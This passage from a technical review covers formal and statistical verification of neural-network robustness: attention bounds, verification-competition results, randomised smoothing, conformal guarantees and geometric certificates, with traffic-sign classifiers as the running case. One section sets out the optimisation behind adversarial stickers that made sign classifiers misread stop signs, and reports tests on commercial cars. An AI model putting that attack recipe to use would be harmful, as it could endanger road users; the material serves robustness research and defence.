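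The tests covered models with up to six layers, eight heads and vectors of length 512, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. There were 140 queries per model, again with one changed word but distance measured in the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

The new bounds made little difference with one layer, but with six layers the largest radius the optimised version could prove was up to 3.6 times that of the fixed plane, and up to about 2.7 times on TinyBERT. These are best cases, so they aren't directly comparable with the other study's average gains of a few per cent. Both papers report that the advantage grows with depth, which makes sense because an error in one product feeds into all later layers.

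On six-layer models for film reviews, the optimised version took 974 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for the fixed plane and 13 seconds for the simple rule. The simple rule looks like the better choice for a first attempt, although it sometimes gives weaker guarantees than the fixed plane.

### Keeping the softmax weights together

Better planes for the products don't solve the problem that softmax weights depend on one another. Take one patch with three scores, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the three values be 1, 1 and 0. The output is then a₁ + a₂. It is largest when the first two scores are 1 and the third is −1:

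2e / (2e + 1/e) ≈ 0.94

The weights always add up to 1, and the output can't exceed that. Bounding each weight separately gives a looser limit. The weight a₁ is largest when its own score is 1 and the other two are −1, which gives e / (e + 2/e) ≈ 0.79. The same limit applies to a₂, so the separate bounds allow their sum to reach 1.57.

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tightened the bounds on individual attention weights by using curved bounds, with a convex function of the scores below each weight and a concave one above it. Because these functions depend on the same scores, they retain some of the connection between weights. The method still bounds the softmax before accounting for the values it will multiply.

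The verifier STR-Cert uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. It replaces the weight with the widest range by 1 minus the others. In the example, all three weights range from 0.06 to 0.79, so the choice is arbitrary, but it strongly affects the upper limit on the output, a₁ + a₂. Replacing a₁ turns the output into 1 − a₃, which is at most 0.94, the exact answer, while replacing a₃ leaves the output unchanged, with a limit of 1.57. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the substitution never reduced the number of proofs.

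Vertex-Softmax gives the exact answer every time. If only one score varies, and y is its exponential, the output has the form

(cy + A) / (y + D)

where c is the corresponding value and A and D come from the other scores. The slope of this expression never changes sign, so its largest value is at one end of the range. Repeating the argument for each score shows that the maximum lies at a corner of the box of scores. With n patches there are 2ⁿ corners, but most can't be best. The best corner always sets the scores with the largest values to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits. The program therefore sorts the patches by value and tries each cut-off point, which takes n + 1 calculations.

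In the example, raising none, one, two or all three of the scores gives 0.67, 0.89, 0.94 and 0.67 respectively, so the exact maximum is 0.94.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved that no sound method can give a tighter bound than Vertex-Softmax if it uses only fixed coefficients for the values and separate limits on the scores. A verifier could often use more information than that. For example, if pixel changes always raise or lower all three scores by the same amount, every weight stays at ⅓ and the output stays at 0.67, but Vertex-Softmax would still report 0.94.

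On artificial attention problems with 4 to 128 scores, its bounds were tighter at every size than those from one of Wei and colleagues' methods, and it was faster. Above 16 scores, though, neither method certified anything at the radius tested. The table shows results on images. The first four rows give the share of correctly classified images for small attention classifiers of handwritten digits. The last two give certified accuracy for a complete transformer layer, where the verifier used the better of the CROWN and Vertex-Softmax bounds for each rival class.

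| Task | Radius | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 0.005 | 12.6% | 15.0% |

The improvement is very large for two classes but much less useful for ten, and a proof for a sign classifier has to rule out 42 other classes. The CIFAR-10 network was only 34.6% accurate, and all of these networks have a single attention block.

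Better bounds can also certify more cases than a longer search. On one set of tiny blocks with four scores per row, Vertex-Softmax certified 62.5% of the cases, compared with 50.0% for a branch-and-bound verifier. It took less than a tenth of a second per case, while branch and bound ran for minutes, with a limit of 600 seconds.

### Splitting curved functions

Branch and bound can split a ReLU at zero into two linear pieces that need no relaxation, but splitting the range of an exponential or a product leaves smaller curved pieces that still need one. For a product xy, where x and y have lower bounds lₓ and l_y, one lower bounding plane has error (x − lₓ)(y − l_y), which is at most the product of the two ranges' widths. When both range from −1 to 1, the error can be as large as 4. Splitting the range of x at zero halves this maximum to 2, and another split halves it again, but no finite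 number of splits removes the error.

GenBaB, which is part of α,β-CROWN, extends case splitting to such functions. Its developers drew on this work to create a vision-transformer benchmark, which has been in the competition since 2023. Ladner and colleagues give details of the benchmark's two networks.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
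| Patch size | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Patches in a 32 × 32 image | 4 | 16 |
| Training | adversarial, at 2/255 | adversarial plus a small interval loss, at 1/255 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Each of the 200 instances is a robustness query at a radius of 1/255, or one camera level, with a time limit of 100 seconds.

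In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. The designers removed two kinds of images before drawing their sample, so this fraction isn't a certified accuracy. As in the ResNet benchmarks, they excluded images that were easy to verify with simple CROWN-style bounds. They also excluded images for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, so most of the remaining properties are probably true. All 123 proofs needed more than a quick bound, which shows that splitting on curved functions works at this size.

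### The tool that reported 200 proofs

Another entrant, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 properties as proved. If correct, this would be a remarkable advance, since the overall winner left 77 of these instances without a proof, but ACT finished only tenth of thirteen tools overall.

The benchmark can't show whether ACT's answers are sound. Under the competition's rules, a claimed proof counts as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The designers had already removed images for which a thorough attack could find counterexamples, so very few counterexamples may remain to expose a mistake. A program that reported every property as proved, without doing any calculation, could have achieved the same result. The designers acknowledge this weakness and refer readers to separate tests of soundness that include vision transformers.

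ACT's developers describe a general framework that computes bounds and refines them by branch and bound. To detect unsound bounds, the tool also runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the results fall within the bounds it computed. This check can reveal a mistake but can't rule one out, because the samples may miss the inputs on which the bounds fail. The developers don't mention attention or softmax, so their description doesn't explain why ACT would do so much better on this benchmark than α,β-CROWN. Even if all 200 properties are true, ACT's bounds could be unsound. Until someone checks them, the 123 proofs are the more credible figure.

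### Proofs for text in photographs

The experiment closest to sign recognition is probably in STR-Cert, where Shao and colleagues verified networks that read words in photographs, a task that includes reading number plates. A query is robust only if the whole predicted word stays the same, so the proof has to cover every character.

One study compared a five-layer vision transformer of about 700,000 parameters with two networks of about 500,000 parameters that combine convolutions with an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence one step at a time. All three models had adversarial training. The verifier extends DeepPoly and doesn't split the problem into cases. The study's table averages results over six datasets, using the first 200 correctly read images from each.

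| Network | Radius 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, simple decoder | 97% | 73% | 40% | – | 49 s |
| LSTM, attention decoder | 91% | 60% | 29% | – | 92 s |
| Vision transformer | 97% | 71% | 55% | 26% | 14 s |

The last two radii are roughly one and a quarter and two and a half camera levels. The vision transformer was the fastest to verify and kept the most proofs at a radius of 0.005. An LSTM also multiplies uncertain numbers at every step, so errors build up as the word gets longer. The transformer predicts all the characters in parallel, and its certified share fell less as words got longer.

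Transformers are therefore not always the hardest networks to verify. But the comparison with LSTMs is weak evidence about convolutional sign classifiers, which have neither recurrence nor attention. A sign classifier also predicts only one label rather than a whole word, which should make its proofs easier. However, Shao and colleagues had to train their own small transformer because the pre-trained ones were too large for their method.

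### The distance to a full-sized sign classifier

None of these experiments used traffic signs, so the best available comparison is by size. A developer who wants a vision transformer for signs can fine-tune a standard pre-trained one. ViT-Tiny, the smallest in common use, has between five and six million parameters, about 75 times as many as the competition's larger network. ViT-Base has 86 million, about 1,100 times as many.

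Parameter counts were misleading for convolutional networks, and for transformers the number of attention scores is a better measure of what a verifier has to bound. The table gives this number as layers × heads × patches², leaving out the extra position that many vision transformers add to collect information for the final label.

| Network | Patches | Layers × heads | Attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|
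| Competition, first network | 4 | 2 × 3 | 96 |
| Competition, second network | 16 | 3 × 3 | 2,304 |
| The second network on a 48 × 48 sign | 36 | 3 × 3 | 11,664 |
| ViT-Tiny, 224 × 224 image | 196 | 12 × 3 | 1,382,976 |
| ViT-Base, 224 × 224 image | 196 | 12 × 12 | 5,531,904 |

By this measure, ViT-Tiny is about 600 times as large as the bigger competition network, and four times as deep. Depth may be the more serious problem, because the proved radius shrank quickly between one and three layers in the text experiments. A designer could avoid much of the growth in scores by keeping the images small. Signs are legible at 48 × 48 pixels, and a three-layer network with 36 patches would have about five times as many scores as the one that α,β-CROWN can already handle in part. Such a network might not be accurate enough on GTSRB, but it seems a more realistic target for a proof than a pre-trained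 model.

### Replacing attention altogether

*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) reaches a larger scale by removing ordinary attention from the transformer. The goal is a small Lipschitz constant, which makes the search for a proof unnecessary. Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs, because it multiplies its inputs together and the products can change ever faster as the inputs grow.

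The model builds on ShiftViT, in which each position passes part of its feature vector to its neighbours instead of computing attention weights. This shift is a linear operation. The model replaces other parts of ShiftViT that made the Lipschitz constant large or training unstable. Its normalisation step subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and its activation function never increases distances.

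LipShiFT has 49 million parameters. The table gives accuracy and certified accuracy for ℓ₂ changes of up to 36/255. CertViT is an earlier transformer that keeps a modified form of attention with a finite Lipschitz constant. The residual network, CHORD LiResNet, is convolutional and has the same number of parameters as LipShiFT.

| Dataset | LipShiFT | CertViT | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
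| CIFAR-10 | 73.6% / 65.2% | 75.1% / 33.1% | 87.0% / 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.5% / 35.8% | 46.2% / 9.1% | 62.1% / 50.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 36.2% / 28.1% | 36.3% / 2.3% | 48.4% / 37.0% |

LipShiFT certifies far more images than CertViT at almost the same accuracy, but the residual network is clearly better on both measures. Some of that lead may come from training data, because the residual network was trained on additional computer-generated images for all three datasets, and LipShiFT only for the first two.

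The certified figures also depend on how Menon and colleagues calculate the Lipschitz constant. They train their network with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. When they evaluate the network after training, they multiply its constant by 1 minus the dropout rate as an empirical correction. A certificate is valid only if the constant is not an underestimate, so the figures hold only if that correction is justified.

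Even if it is, on a 48 × 48 sign the guarantee covers only ℓ∞ boxes of less than half a camera level, whereas the competition's attention networks have proofs at a full level on smaller images. LipShiFT has no attention, so its 49 million parameters are not evidence that verifiers can handle attention at that scale.

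## Statistical certificates from random sampling

All the verifiers described so far work through a network layer by layer, which limits the size of the networks they can handle. Randomised smoothing needs only the labels a network gives to noisy copies of an image. It has produced certificates for ViT-Base, which is far larger than any attention network in the previous section's experiments. However, these certificates apply to a modified classifier instead of the network itself, and each one has a small probability of being wrong.

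### Voting over noisy copies

Smoothing builds a new classifier g from any classifier f, called the base classifier. It makes noisy copies of an image x by adding to each pixel value an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The label g(x) is the one f is most likely to give such a copy.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this winning label. If p is above ½, then g gives the same label to every image closer to x than

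R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Distance here means the ℓ₂ norm. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.58.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

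1. The program classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label as its guess at the winner.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get that label.
3. From the count, it calculates a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above ½, the program puts it into the formula and reports the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower limit on p is 0.989 and the radius is 0.57.

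### Why a small shift can't overturn the vote

Changing the image x by δ shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by δ. To bound how many votes the winning label can lose, we assume only that it has a share p of the votes at x, and look for the base classifier under which it would lose the most.

The shift makes copies far out in the direction of δ more likely and copies on the opposite side less likely. The worst base classifier therefore gives the rival label to every copy beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the winning label to every other copy. If the winning label has a share p, this boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The winning label keeps its majority until the shift moves the image to the boundary.

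The example network comes close to this worst case. Its label changes at the line x₁ = 1.25, which is 1.25 away from the centre (0, 0). With σ = 0.5, about 0.64% of the noisy points get the wrong label, nearly all of them beyond that line. So p is 0.9936, and the formula gives a radius of 1.245.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the base classifier, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote at x would make g switch labels.

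### The smoothed classifier and the original network

A certificate for the smoothed classifier g doesn't cover the base classifier f, which may still mislabel images within the certified radius. The guarantee is therefore useful on the road only if the car runs g. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) points out that g is deterministic, despite the name of the method. But a real system can only approximate g by classifying a finite number of noisy copies of each image.

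Predicting a label takes far fewer copies than certifying it. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got 65% accuracy from 100 copies per image, in 0.15 seconds. The program abstained on 12% of the images because no label was clearly ahead, and using 10,000 copies reduced this to 1%. An attacker could cause an abstention by moving an image close to the edge of its certified ball, where the vote may be almost even.

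The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately, so a program could issue up to about 13 wrong certificates on average across the 12,630 test images of GTSRB. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, making errors a thousand times less likely lowers the largest possible radius only from 0.95 to 0.91.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position*, a paper on certified robustness and security, that a certificate gives a distance within which the label stays the same, but the label may be wrong. Researchers know the true class in an experiment, but it isn't available to check against when a car is on the road. If an attacker alters an image before it reaches the classifier, the altered image can get its own certificate for the wrong label. This also applies to exact proofs.

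### From a ball to a box

Most of the proofs in earlier sections cover an ℓ∞ box. As with Lipschitz-bounded networks, an ℓ₂ ball around an image contains only much smaller boxes. For an image with n pixel values, the corners of a box of half-width ε lie ε√n from its centre, so the largest box that fits inside a ball of radius R has half-width R/√n. The table shows this limit for R = 0.58.

| Colour image | Pixel values | Largest box in the ball |
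|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 2.7/255 |
| 48 × 48 | 6,912 | 1.8/255 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.4/255 |

Certifying a larger box requires more noise. For the radii in the binarised traffic-sign benchmark, on a 48 × 48 image with p = 0.99, σ would have to be 0.14 for a radius of 1 camera level, 0.42 for 3, 0.70 for 5, 1.40 for 10 and 2.10 for 15. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at the two largest radii σ would exceed the whole range from black to white. Few classifiers could recognise a sign in 99% of copies with that much noise.

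Other kinds of noise don't remove the problem. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the certified ℓ∞ radii as inherently small because of theoretical limits. Blum and colleagues proved such a limit in 2020.

For any noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of s per pixel value, the variance in the direction of a corner of the box, averaged over all the corners, is s². The standard deviation is therefore at most s in the direction of at least one corner, which is ε√n away from the image. If s is much smaller than ε√n, the noisy copies of the image and those of that corner hardly overlap, so some base classifier could give nearly all the copies in one group the right label and nearly all those in the other a wrong one. To rule this out for every base classifier, the noise has to grow in proportion to ε√n.

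The table's comparison of image sizes is too pessimistic in assuming the same σ for all three. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise. Suppose a program enlarges a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 by turning each pixel into 49 copies. A classifier that averaged each group of 49 would reduce the noise by a factor of seven, so it could tolerate seven times as much. The certified ball's radius would be seven times as large, and the largest box inside it would again have a radius of 2.7/255. Enlarging a photograph of a sign therefore need not shrink the box, but it can't make the box bigger.

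Researchers have also adapted smoothing to geometric changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing with asymmetric noise, which can certify stretched regions instead of balls.

### Large networks and noisy images

The proof uses only the share of votes, not internal details such as unstable neurons or softmax weights, so it is the same for a convolutional network, a transformer or any other program that returns a label. In Li and colleagues' survey, smoothing methods were the only ones that had scaled to ImageNet.

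Cohen and colleagues certified ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, on 500 ImageNet images. The table shows the best noise level they found for each radius.

| ℓ₂ radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A change of length 1.0 could move a single pixel value by 255 levels or 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each. More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy falls.

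The formula holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier is accurate on noisy images. Lin and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, a version of the ViT-Base transformer, at σ = 0.5. After ordinary training, standard smoothing gave the correct label and a certificate for only 0.4% of the images, even at radius zero. After training on noisy images, it did so for 56.5% at radius zero and 34.6% at radius 1.0. The results after noisy training are close to those Cohen and colleagues reported for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, at the same noise level, so the transformer was neither noticeably harder to certify nor clearly more accurate.

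Berghoff and colleagues' GTSRB networks withstood random noise well but failed against deliberately chosen changes. With smoothing, the vote converts resistance to noise into a guarantee against every change within the radius. A developer can improve this guarantee by making the base classifier better at recognising noisy images.

Training a large network from scratch on noisy images takes a lot of computation. Denoised smoothing avoids this by placing a second network, a denoiser, in front of an existing classifier. The denoiser removes noise from each copy, and the classifier labels the result. The two networks together count as the base classifier, so the formula still applies even if the denoiser sometimes distorts the image. A better denoiser or a better pretrained classifier can raise p and therefore the certified radius. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) instead adapts the pretrained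 classifier to noise through parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters.

Combining several networks also raises certified accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, an ensemble trained on noisy images reached 50.1% at radius 0.5, compared with 45.4% for standard smoothing.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to models that answer in text, in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. A second model sorts the answers to the noisy images into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the program counts the votes for each class. The second model can make mistakes. If there are two classes and it confuses them with probability e, below ½, a lower limit q on the counted share becomes

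p ≥ (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

When q is above ½, the right-hand side is at least q, so the program can use q as the limit even if the only known bound on e is that it is below ½.

### The cost of sampling

Smoothing replaces the search for a proof with many forward passes, each classifying one noisy copy of the image. With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image using a 110-layer residual network and 110 seconds per ImageNet image using ResNet-50. The number of copies also limits the radius, because even a unanimous vote can't show that p is exactly 1. The table gives the radius at σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence.

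| Noisy copies | All agree | 99% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Seferis and colleagues argue that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of copies is enough, with minimal loss. For an image on which 99% of the copies agree, using 1,000 copies instead of 100,000 reduces the radius by about 14%, which may well be acceptable. Using only 100 reduces it by about 41%.

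Laplace-bridged smoothing, Lin and colleagues' own method, avoids nearly all of the forward passes. It runs the network once on the clean image and calculates how the features entering the last layer respond to small changes in the pixels. Treating that response as linear, it estimates how noise would spread the class scores, then approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution. Drawing 100,000 samples from this distribution takes little computation because each sample has only one number per class. The method finds the share of samples in which the same class has the highest probability, and uses a lower limit on that share in the usual formula.

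The table shows the time per CIFAR-10 image on two small computers, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4.

| Device | Network | Standard smoothing | Laplace-bridged | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson | ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33× |
| Jetson | SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s | 28× |
| Raspberry Pi | SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494× |
| Raspberry Pi | ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 267× |

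The certificates are doubtful. The 99.9% confidence covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the error from using it in place of the network. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet comes close to the distribution it replaces when the scores vary little, but their algorithm does not reduce the radius to account for any remaining error. The linear approximation is also meant for small changes, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 28, many times any radius the method certifies.

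Lin and colleagues' own results suggest that the error is large. They report that, with ordinary training and noise of σ = 0.5, Laplace-bridged smoothing certified the correct label for 85.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius zero, compared with 8.4% for standard smoothing. A certificate at radius zero requires only that more than half of the noisy copies get the right label, and 100,000 copies are enough to estimate that share to within about half a percentage point. If both figures come from the same network, as the description of the experiment suggests, most of the new method's certificates are invalid for the smoothed classifier they are supposed to cover.

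Other methods save time but keep the actual votes. Betting CS, from the same comparison, uses more efficient confidence limits. For classifiers trained on noisy images, it cut the time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, and certified accuracy hardly changed. It is therefore a safer choice, although the speedup is much smaller.

### Guarantees over a distribution of changes

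Conformal verification also samples at random but leaves the network unchanged. It aims to show that nearly all changes in a box are safe, as measured by a probability distribution chosen in advance.

The method rests on sorting. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) describes the basic step, which is to draw independent samples of a single number, put them in order, and show that one of them marks a chosen quantile of the distribution. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) sets out a simple way to apply this to a network:

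1. The program draws random images from the box and records the network's outputs as a reference.
2. It draws a second, independent set of images for calibration, and gives each a score for how far its output lies from what the first set suggests.
3. It sorts the scores and picks one near the top.
4. It builds a box in the space of outputs that contains every output with a score up to that value.

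If this output box contains no unsafe output, the program reports that the property holds.

The verifier NNV has a statistical mode, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe in *NNV3*. It trains a simpler model to imitate the network, then uses calibration images to bound the difference between the two. With at least 99.9% confidence, the set of outputs it produces will contain the network's output for a new random image with a probability of at least 99.9%.

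This takes 9,230 calibration images per property, regardless of the network's size. The simplest case, in which the set must contain every calibration output, shows why thousands are needed. If more than 0.1% of the distribution lay outside the set, the chance that the outputs of 6,905 random images would all fall inside it would be below 0.1%. The figure of 9,230 matches the number needed when the set may leave out the single most extreme output.

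Tumlin and colleagues tried this on three randomly chosen properties of the competition's simplified YOLO detector, at a radius of 1/255. The program took 111 to 132 seconds per property and reported that all three held. α,β-CROWN has proved 66 of that benchmark's 72 properties outright, so the test shows that the method runs on such a network but not that it is needed there.

The 0.1% of images that the guarantee leaves out can include the ones an attacker would choose. Suppose the margin of a sign classifier depends equally on all 6,912 pixel values and changes linearly with each. An attacker moves every value by ε in the harmful direction, while random changes mostly cancel out. If the program draws each change uniformly between −ε and ε, 99.9% of the random images lower the margin by less than about 2% of the reduction the attacker can achieve. An image with a margin of 1 could therefore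 pass the conformal test comfortably, even if the worst image in the box lowered the margin by 10.

Smoothing uses random samples only to estimate p, and there is a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high. If it isn't, the formula covers every change within the radius. A conformal guarantee, by contrast, can be correct even if the box contains an adversarial example.

A distribution can still be appropriate when no attacker is involved, as with sensor noise. The guarantee then depends on how closely the chosen distribution matches what the camera records.

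NNV and its Python successor, n2v, both entered the 2026 competition with conformal verification among their methods. Ladner and colleagues note that this method gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition counts all properties reported as holding in a single category, so the totals for NNV (1,028) and n2v (632) may include some statistical results.

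## Camera motion, weather and stickers on signs

The proofs and certificates described so far cover changes to stored pixel values. On a road, many changes happen before the camera takes the picture, including stickers on the sign, an angled approach and fog. Most of these lie far outside an ℓ∞ box of one or two camera levels. But some depend on only one or two numbers, such as an angle or the density of the fog, which makes them easier to verify than thousands of independent pixel changes.

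### Stickers that fool a classifier

The best-known attack on real signs comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Tiny pixel changes would be lost in printing or too faint for a distant camera, so they designed visible black and white stickers that look like graffiti. Their program searches for a pattern δ that minimises

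λ‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + the average of J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)) over many photographs xᵢ

The mask M confines the pattern to chosen areas of the sign, and λ sets how strongly the program penalises large changes. N is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. Tᵢ rotates and scales the pattern to fit photograph i, and J is low when the network gives the label the attacker wants. The photographs show the sign from different distances and angles, and in different light, so the pattern has to work in all of them. To place the stickers, the program first lets the pattern cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. It then restricts the pattern to the areas where the changes were concentrated.

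Eykholt and colleagues tested two classifiers they had trained themselves. The first was 91% accurate on LISA, a set of American signs. The stickers made it give the attackers' chosen wrong label in every stationary test and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The second was 95.7% accurate on GTSRB, and the stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames. One stop sign was classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The frames from one drive, like the images in a GTSRB sequence, are far from independent. The attackers also had full access to the networks, which classified cropped signs without a detector.

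*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed speed-limit signs, made without knowledge of the car's network, consistently fooled a commercial car under real driving conditions.

### Tests on four commercial cars

A larger test was more reassuring. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, and designed each attack using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They then drove towards the altered signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

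Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. Each combination had three runs, which all gave the same result.

| Car | Sign | Remembers a sign that has disappeared | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | no | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | stop | yes | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | 25 mph | yes | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | 25 mph | yes | 0 of 6 |
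| 4 | 25 mph | yes | 0 of 6 |

The attacks had an overall success rate of 6.7%. The papers that introduced them had reported an average of 51.6% for transfers from one research network to another.

Wang and colleagues think that memory explains much of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach. Suppose the approach contains m periods, each long enough for the car to register the sign, and the attack hides it in each period with probability f, independently of the others. The sign then stays hidden with probability

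fᵐ

With f = 0.9 and m = 5, this is 59%. Making the car detect a sign that isn't there is easier, because one success is enough. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ, or 67% for f = 0.2 and m = 5.

They applied a version of this formula to outdoor measurements on research detectors, where the attacker knew the network. The average success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for Eykholt and colleagues' method, and from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2% for the other two attacks. The formula may exaggerate the drop, because an attack that works at one distance is probably more likely to work at the next.

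But memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance. Car 1 had no such memory and resisted all six attacks, while the only car that an attack fooled had it. The attacks may have transferred poorly from public detectors to the cars' networks, whose designs are secret. An attacker who obtained one of those networks might do much better.

If a car remembers the signs it reads, one correct reading during the approach defeats an attempt to hide a sign, so a guarantee for a single frame could be enough. But the car can also remember a false reading, so a guarantee against misreadings would have to hold for every frame.

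### How far outside the box these changes lie

A white sticker on a red sign raises the green and blue values beneath it from perhaps 0.1 to 0.9, a change of about 200 camera levels. The proofs for GTSRB networks with ordinary training covered changes of about two levels on average. A sticker covering 5% of a 48 × 48 image changes about 115 of the 2,304 pixels, but the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel value.

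Making the box large enough to contain the sticker doesn't help. At a radius of 0.5, the box around every image contains the same grey picture, with every pixel at 0.5. A network gives that picture only one label, so it can't be robust at this radius for two signs of different classes, whatever the verifier or training method.

A small tilt takes the image outside the box almost as quickly. A 3° rotation moves a point 20 pixels from the centre by about one pixel. A one-pixel shift can change a pixel's value from nearly 0 to nearly 1 where a black digit meets a white background.

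A sticker's designer can choose the colour of every pixel in it, but a rotation has only one parameter, its angle. Proofs for rotations therefore use a set of images parameterised by that angle.

### From one number to bounds on every pixel

Brightness is the simplest case. If every pixel value rises by b, the new image is x + b, and if contrast changes by a factor a, it is ax. Both formulas are linear in the unknown, b or a, because the photograph x is fixed. A developer can give the network a new first layer, which takes b as its only input and produces the brightened image. Two more ReLUs per pixel value keep the results between 0 and 1. The verifier then has one uncertain input instead of 6,912, so it can split the range of b into short intervals, as verifiers do with the five inputs of ACAS Xu.

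Rotation takes more work because the pixels move. To find a pixel's value after a rotation by θ, a program rotates the pixel's position back by θ and looks up the original image there. That position usually falls between four pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of their values (bilinear interpolation). The result is a curved, kinked function of θ.

Semantify-NN, an early verifier whose experiments included GTSRB, bounds each operation in this calculation, such as the sine and cosine, and combines the bounds. The errors add up, as they do in interval bound propagation. DeepG instead treats the whole calculation as one function of θ and finds a straight line below it and another above it. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepG's three steps. Suppose one pixel's value is t², where t runs from 0 to 1 over the range of angles.

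1. DeepG samples some angles and finds a line that lies below the sampled values with the smallest average gap. For samples at 0, 0.5 and 1, one such line is 0.5t. Between the samples it can be too high: at t = 0.25, the line is at 0.125 but the pixel value is only 0.0625.
2. It calculates how fast the gap between curve and line can change. Here the gap is t² − 0.5t, and its slope is never steeper than 1.5.
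3. It divides the range into short intervals, calculates the gap in the middle of each, and subtracts the most that the gap could shrink before the interval's edge. With ten intervals, the smallest gap at a midpoint is −0.0625 and the allowance is 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. DeepG therefore lowers the line by 0.1375, which makes it a valid bound for every t. With 100 intervals, lowering it by 0.07 is enough.

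The same steps give an upper line. CROWN can then continue its backward pass one step beyond the pixels by replacing each pixel with one of its two lines. This gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in θ, so the bound's minimum lies at one end of the range of θ.

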